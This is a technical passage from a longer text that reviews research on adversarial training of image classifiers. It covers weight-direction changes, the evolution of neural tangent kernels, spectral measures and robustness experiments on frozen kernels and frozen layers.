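In a lazy network, training barely changes the direction of any weight vector. In the earlier example with 10,000 units, each vector had length 28 and moved by 0.01, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions differs from 1 by less than one ten-millionth.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured this cosine on CIFAR-10 for the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-34. For each unit, let $w^{(0)}$ be the random starting vector, $w$ the vector after clean training, and $w'$ the vector after adversarial training that continues from $w$. Let $\theta(z,z')$ be the absolute value of the cosine similarity between $z$ and $z'$. For most units, $\theta(w^{(0)},w)$ and $\theta(w^{(0)},w')$ were small (for example, at most 0.2), while $\theta(w,w')$ was large (for example, at least 0.8). At a cosine of 0.2, only 4% of the trained vector's squared length lies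 along the starting direction. Clean training had therefore replaced nearly all of the random weights, and adversarial training changed the result much less.

The effect on robustness was still large. In the ResNet-34 experiment, the clean weights gave more than 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and the adversarially trained ones gave more than 65% and 42%. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification. In their account, adversarial training mostly keeps the features that clean training found but removes the dense mixtures from them. These mixtures are small components spread over all the hidden directions. They barely affect clean images, but an attack can exploit them.

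A cosine of 0.8 still reflects a moderate change. If two vectors of length 1 have this cosine, the part of one perpendicular to the other has length 0.6, or 36% of the squared length. The ResNet-34 measurement also depends on when training stops. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so with longer training units would go on changing, and two of them could even swap places. The researchers therefore ended adversarial training as soon as the network matched the accuracy of an earlier adversarially trained one. The high cosine shows that a moderate change is enough for robustness, but not that long adversarial training leaves the features nearly intact.

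In a second experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the dense mixtures more directly. They rebuilt 100 images as weighted sums of a network's features using Lasso, which penalizes large weights and so tends to produce sums with few terms. Rebuilding the images took fewer terms with adversarially trained features than with cleanly trained ones. They then rebuilt adversarial perturbations from the adversarially trained features. Perturbations that fool a clean network needed more terms than those that fool a robust one, as one would expect if attacks on clean networks exploit something dense. This second comparison may favour the robust network, though, because the perturbations that fool it come from its input gradients, which are already combinations of its first-layer weights.

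### When the tangent kernel moves and settles

Weight vectors can turn without changing what the network as a whole computes, for instance if two units exchange roles. The empirical tangent kernel, which is the tangent kernel of a finite network at a given moment of training, doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same if two units swap places. Researchers compare two kernel matrices on the same images by the distance

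$$S(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F},$$

which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It ignores their overall size.

Loo, Hasani and colleagues tracked this kernel in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022). They measured it on 500 training images while training ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Their attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. Under both clean and adversarial training, the kernel changed quickly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two kinds of training led to different kernels.

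Loo and colleagues also trained some networks on clean images for 50 epochs and then on perturbed images for another 50. The kernel had settled by the switch and then changed again, but this second change was small compared with the one at the start of training. They take this as a sign that the clean kernel is more similar to the adversarial kernel than to the initial one. This agrees with the cosines between weight vectors.

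Tsilivis and Kempe compared clean and adversarial training with a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on MNIST, using the stronger attacks standard for these datasets (8/255 and 0.3, respectively). Under adversarial training, the kernel turned further from its starting direction than under clean training, but it stopped turning and growing after a few epochs. Under clean training, it kept growing until much later, and its final norm was orders of magnitude larger. They suggest that this difference in norm is natural, since each entry of the kernel measures the similarity of two images and a robust network should apply a stricter standard of similarity. They conclude that adversarial training enters a lazy phase much earlier than clean training.

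This earlier settling may not happen in every setup. Loo and colleagues saw both kernels settle within about the same 30 epochs at 4/255, and the adversarial kernel took longer at 8/255. The two studies used different architectures, and Tsilivis and Kempe also trained with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and without weight decay or data augmentation. Any of these choices could affect when the kernel settles.

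A longer experiment showed that the kernel can start moving again. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs at 8/255 and cut the learning rate to a tenth after epochs 100 and 150, a common schedule for adversarial training. They compared clean training, FGSM training, PGD training and a variant of PGD training called TE, which avoids robust overfitting. They describe three stages:

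- In roughly the first 10 epochs, the kernel changes rapidly.
- From then until epoch 100, it hardly changes from one epoch to the next.
- After the first cut in the learning rate, it changes sharply again and continues to change until training ends.

Loo and colleagues stopped at epoch 100, so they would have missed the third stage. This stage limits how far fixed-kernel theory can describe a trained network, even if the theory is applied only after the first few epochs. The kernel explanations of robust overfitting, for example, assume that the kernel stays fixed throughout training.

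The kernel may still drift somewhat during the quiet middle stage. The distance $S$ grows like the square of the angle, so a distance of only 0.001 between consecutive epochs corresponds to an angle of 2.6 degrees, and 35 such steps in the same direction would add up to a right angle. Loo and colleagues also measured the distance to the final kernel, which avoids this problem, and their curves support a real slowdown within the first 100 epochs.

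The studies also disagree about when the attack starts to matter. Li and colleagues report that all their training methods reach the same kernel in the first stage and separate only after the learning rate drops. The kernels can't be exactly the same, because before epoch 100 the team measured more evenly spread eigenvalues in the adversarially trained kernels than in the clean one. The kernels are probably much closer to each other than to the kernel at initialization, which would fit what Loo and colleagues saw after their switch at epoch 50.

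### Which directions and classes the kernel favours

For the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks, the robust eigenfeatures mostly have the largest eigenvalues. Tsilivis and Kempe therefore measured how much of a changing kernel's weight lies at the top of its spectrum, using the share

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, this share became and stayed larger under adversarial training than under clean training. The top eigenvectors also rotated more. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the network learns new robust features and relies more on them. That is plausible, but they measured the robustness of individual eigenfeatures only for fixed kernels and assume that the same ordering holds after the kernel changes.

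On MNIST, the result depended on the attack used in training. With FGSM, the share fell below its level under clean training. The paper links this drop to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

Loo and colleagues describe the spectrum by its effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j},$$

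which is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and $n$ if all $n$ are equal. They found a higher effective rank under adversarial training. A more even spectrum seems to contradict a heavier top, but the two measures respond to different parts of the spectrum.

For example, one kernel on 500 images could have 20 equal eigenvalues that make up half of the total, with the other 480 sharing the rest equally. Another could have 100 equal eigenvalues that make up the whole total. The top 20 account for 96% of the sum of squared eigenvalues in the first kernel and 20% in the second, yet the first also has the higher effective rank (196 against 100) because of its long tail. So adversarial training could increase the shares of the largest and smallest eigenvalues while reducing the share of those in the middle. Nobody seems to have computed both measures on the same networks, so this is only one possible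 explanation.

Effective rank is a poor sign of robustness. Li and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks had a higher effective rank than clean-trained ones up to epoch 100. After the learning rate dropped, effective rank was about the same for clean, FGSM and PGD training, and lower for TE.

A better candidate is how much classes share features. A network with ten outputs has one tangent kernel per class. Kernel specialization compares how well a class's own kernel matches that class's labels with how well the kernels of all classes match them on average. A value of 1 means the class's own kernel matches no better than the average. On CIFAR-10, Loo and colleagues found lower average specialization under adversarial training, and suggest that this training promotes features shared between classes. Wheels, which cars and trucks share, would be one example.

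Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed the kernel on perturbed images: networks with specialization close to 1 tended to be more robust. They found no such relation on clean images. They suspect that robust networks use features of other classes to classify perturbed images, while non-robust networks depend on features of a single class. These are correlations across a handful of training methods, and neither group directly changed how features are shared to test whether this affects robustness.

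Images of the features show the change less precisely. Loo and colleagues searched for images whose weight gradients align with the kernel's top eigenvectors. The images looked like noise for the initial kernel. They contained some edges but remained hard to interpret after clean training, and they clearly resembled particular classes after adversarial training. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that images that strongly excite a single unit in a deep layer look meaningful for a robust network but noisy for a clean one. They attribute the noise to the clean network's dense mixtures.

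### How robust a classifier on a frozen kernel can be

These measurements describe the kernel but don't show whether its features are enough for robustness. To test that, Loo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for some number of epochs, stopped at weights $W_t$, and then trained a new classifier of the form

$$f(x)=\nabla_Wf(W_t,x)\cdot(W-W_t).$$

This is the linear formula of the lazy regime, expanded around trained weights instead of random ones. It omits the trained network's output, so the new classifier starts at zero and reuses only that network's kernel. The researchers call this centered training.

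The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under a PGD attack of 4/255. They trained the new classifier on either clean or perturbed images.

| Origin of the frozen kernel | Clean images: clean accuracy | Clean images: robust accuracy | Perturbed images: clean accuracy | Perturbed images: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | 34.1% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
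| 100 epochs of clean training | 85.1% | 41.4% | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.7% | 55.5% | 81.2% | 57.5% |

Ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy. A classifier trained on the adversarial kernel without perturbed images did slightly better, so its robustness must have come from the kernel. Freezing the adversarial kernel around epoch 10 worked best, and a classifier trained the same way then reached 62.1%.

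More surprisingly, the clean kernel gives 41.4% robust accuracy, with large differences between runs, even though the network it comes from has none. Loo and colleagues propose that this happens because a network's output accumulates over training, with each change determined by the kernel at that moment. By about epoch 30 the clean network had nearly fitted its data, so most of its output came from early kernels, which were not yet robust. The later kernel is more robust but contributed little to the output. Centered training removes the accumulated output and fits the labels again with the later kernel alone.

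The initial kernel performed poorly on every measure. Even with clean training it reached only 34.1% clean accuracy, and with adversarial training it was at chance level. This second stage is exactly linear in its weights, so the online-learning argument for convergence applies at any width. But convergence is of little use if no good classifier lies near the starting weights.

Fu and Wang's Adv-NTK did much better with the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks, even against an attack twice as large, so this failure does not show that every fixed initial kernel is useless. Tsilivis and Kempe also continued adversarial training on networks linearized at initialization or after 25 or 50 epochs, without subtracting the network's own output. Training didn't collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with the full network, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy was larger the earlier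 they linearized.

Another experiment points to the same limit of the initial kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe's training-free attack transferred to wide two-layer networks, but the adversarial examples that Loo and colleagues computed from the initial kernel of a ResNet-18 did not transfer at all to the fully trained network.

The 76.2% for adversarial training on a clean kernel is the most surprising number in the table, and Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for it. They suggest that it may help to learn the global structure of the data before the local structure, or to keep the features fixed while the attack changes the inputs. They also acknowledge that PGD was designed to fool ordinary networks and is unproven against centered ones. If its gradient steps get stuck on such a classifier, the true robust accuracy is lower than measured. A check with other attacks is especially desirable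 because the gap between clean and robust accuracy is only 9 points, compared with 30 for ordinary adversarial training.

The baseline is also rather low. Allen-Zhu and Li report 61.4% robust accuracy for ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-34 at the same radius, about the same as the best classifier on an adversarial kernel. The networks and training settings differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the gains over ordinary adversarial training are less certain than the finding that a learned kernel can make a classifier robust. The pattern was similar at 8/255, where clean training gave 49.2% on the adversarial kernel and 32.3% on the clean kernel, compared with 35.8% for ordinary adversarial training.

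### Clean training above frozen robust layers

An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li seems to show the opposite. They trained a ResNet-34 adversarially for 50 epochs, froze the layers below some layer $\ell$, and randomly reinitialized the rest. They then trained those upper layers on clean images for another 50 epochs. Although the lower layers had robust features, the network's robust accuracy was 0%. Further adversarial training of the upper layers restored it.

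Loo and colleagues freeze the gradients with respect to every weight in every layer, so further training can only learn a linear combination of the trained network's features. Allen-Zhu and Li freeze only the lower layers and let the upper layers learn new features from clean images. According to the purification account, these new features pick up their own dense mixtures.

A robust lower layer can't prevent this, because a unit in the next layer can add up thousands of small, individually harmless shifts.

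So the two results don't directly contradict each other, but we still need to explain why one is 0% and the other above 50%. The most obvious candidate explanation is that Allen-Zhu and Li's upper layers can change their features while the centered classifier can't. In a relevant control, Loo and colleagues took the network after 10 epochs of adversarial training, subtracted its output as before, and then trained all its weights on clean images by ordinary gradient descent, so that the kernel could move. Robust accuracy was 45.0% with a small learning rate and 44.4% with a larger one, compared with 62.1% for the frozen kernel. The kernel had moved by distances of only 0.014 and 0.029, or angles of about 10 and 14 degrees.

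Letting the features change therefore lowers robust accuracy by about 17 points, but the network stays far above zero and ends only slightly less robust than the one it started from, which had 48.7% robust accuracy. The random restart probably accounts for much of the remaining drop. The control starts from upper layers that are already robust and stays close to them, whereas the reset layers have to learn everything from clean images.

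Batch normalization may also play a part. It rescales each layer's outputs using averages collected during training, and Loo and colleagues had to hold these averages fixed to keep the kernel constant. When they let the averages change, robust accuracy fell to between 14% and 21% and clean accuracy to between 31% and 52%, so these networks classified poorly even without an attack. Li and colleagues found an effect more specific to robustness. Using the current batch's statistics instead of the collected averages hardly changed clean accuracy but clearly changed robust accuracy on test images.

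The attacks also differ, though not much in size. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by up to 4/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 0.87, and Allen-Zhu and Li mostly used an attack of Euclidean radius 1.

One could separate these explanations by repeating the layer-freezing test with upper layers that start from their adversarially trained weights instead of random ones. If robust accuracy then stays above 40%, the random restart caused the collapse. If it still falls to zero, clean training of nonlinear layers destroys robustness by itself, and the 45% in the control by Loo and colleagues must have another cause, such as the control's fixed averages.

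### Whether features from clean training are enough

The results so far suggest that clean training finds many of the features a robust network uses. Allen-Zhu and Li started the adversarial training of a ResNet-34 from either random or cleanly trained weights. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 61.4% from random weights and 61.9% from cleanly trained ones. At 8/255, it was 45.7% and 46.0%. Li and colleagues replaced the first 100 of 200 adversarial epochs with clean ones and found about the same final performance in 64% of the computing time. Switching to adversarial training after 140 epochs cut the time to 49%, and performance fell slightly when they waited until epoch 160.

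In both experiments, however, the hidden weights could still change after the switch. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* makes a stronger theoretical claim, that the hidden weights may not need to be trained on attacks at all. In its setting, $\mathbb E[y\mid x]=g(Ux)$, where the rows of $U$ are the few relevant directions of the $d$-dimensional input. $\mathrm{AR}(f)$ again measures robustness as an expected worst-case squared error, here relative to the label $y$ and for attacks of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$.

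The main theorem requires that $y$ and the relevant part $Ux$ are together independent of the rest of the input. Then for any predictor $f$, averaging out the irrelevant part gives a predictor that is at least as robust:

$$h(z)=\mathbb E\big[f(x)\mid Ux=z\big],\qquad \mathrm{AR}\big(h(U\,\cdot)\big)\le\mathrm{AR}(f).$$

The proof weakens the attack on $f$ by letting the attacker move the input only within the relevant directions and making them choose the move without seeing the irrelevant part. Both restrictions can only lower the risk of $f$. Because the relevant and irrelevant parts are independent, the average output of $f$ over the irrelevant part, for any such move, equals the output of $h$ at the moved point. The squared error of an average is at most the average squared error, so $h$ does no worse than $f$ against the weakened attack. Since $h$ ignores the irrelevant directions,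 a full attack on $h$ is no stronger than the weakened one.

A robust learner can find the relevant directions by clean training, freeze the hidden weights, and then train only the output weights against an attack. The number of samples and units needed for this last step doesn't depend on $d$. The relevant directions may include non-robust ones, and only the training of the output weights can keep the network from relying on them.

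In simulations with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and a single relevant direction, adversarial training of all layers did considerably worse under attack when it started from random weights than when it started from the right direction. Starting from cleanly trained hidden weights also helped considerably. Every step used fresh samples, so overfitting to a small training set cannot explain the difference. At least in this setting, the attack makes the features harder to find.

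This evidence challenges only the idea that the hidden weights have to change in response to the attack. It doesn't support the lazy regime, because the weights still have to move away from their random initialization for the network to learn the relevant directions.

The independence assumption is essential. Suppose $y=x_1$ and a second coordinate $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, where both have variance 1. On clean data, the best linear predictor uses $x_1$ alone. Under attack, the paper shows that the best weights have the form $(\Sigma+a\varepsilon I)^{-1}\Sigma u_1$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $u_1$ is the relevant direction and $a$ is a positive number. With $a\varepsilon=1$, the weights are about 0.37 on $x_1$ and 0.28 on $x_2$. Spreading the weight over two correlated coordinates keeps most of the signal but makes the predictor less steep, so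 the robust solution uses a direction that clean training ignores.

The theorem also requires an attack limited in Euclidean length. If the attacker can shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the attack can change a linear predictor's output by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights. For independent inputs and a target with weights 0.8 and 0.6, the best predictor whose absolute weights sum to 0.7 has weights 0.45 and 0.25. The ratio of the first weight to the second rises from 1.3 to 1.8, so the predictor's direction differs from the target's even though the inputs are independent. Which features are best under such attacks remains an open question.

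Natural images probably violate the independence assumption, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Most of the image experiments above also limit the change per pixel. The closest test on images is the classifier that Loo and colleagues trained adversarially on a frozen clean kernel. Its 76.2% is consistent with clean features being potentially enough, if the number holds under stronger attacks. But that classifier can adjust a coefficient for every weight in the network, so it has far more freedom than the single layer of output weights in the theorem.
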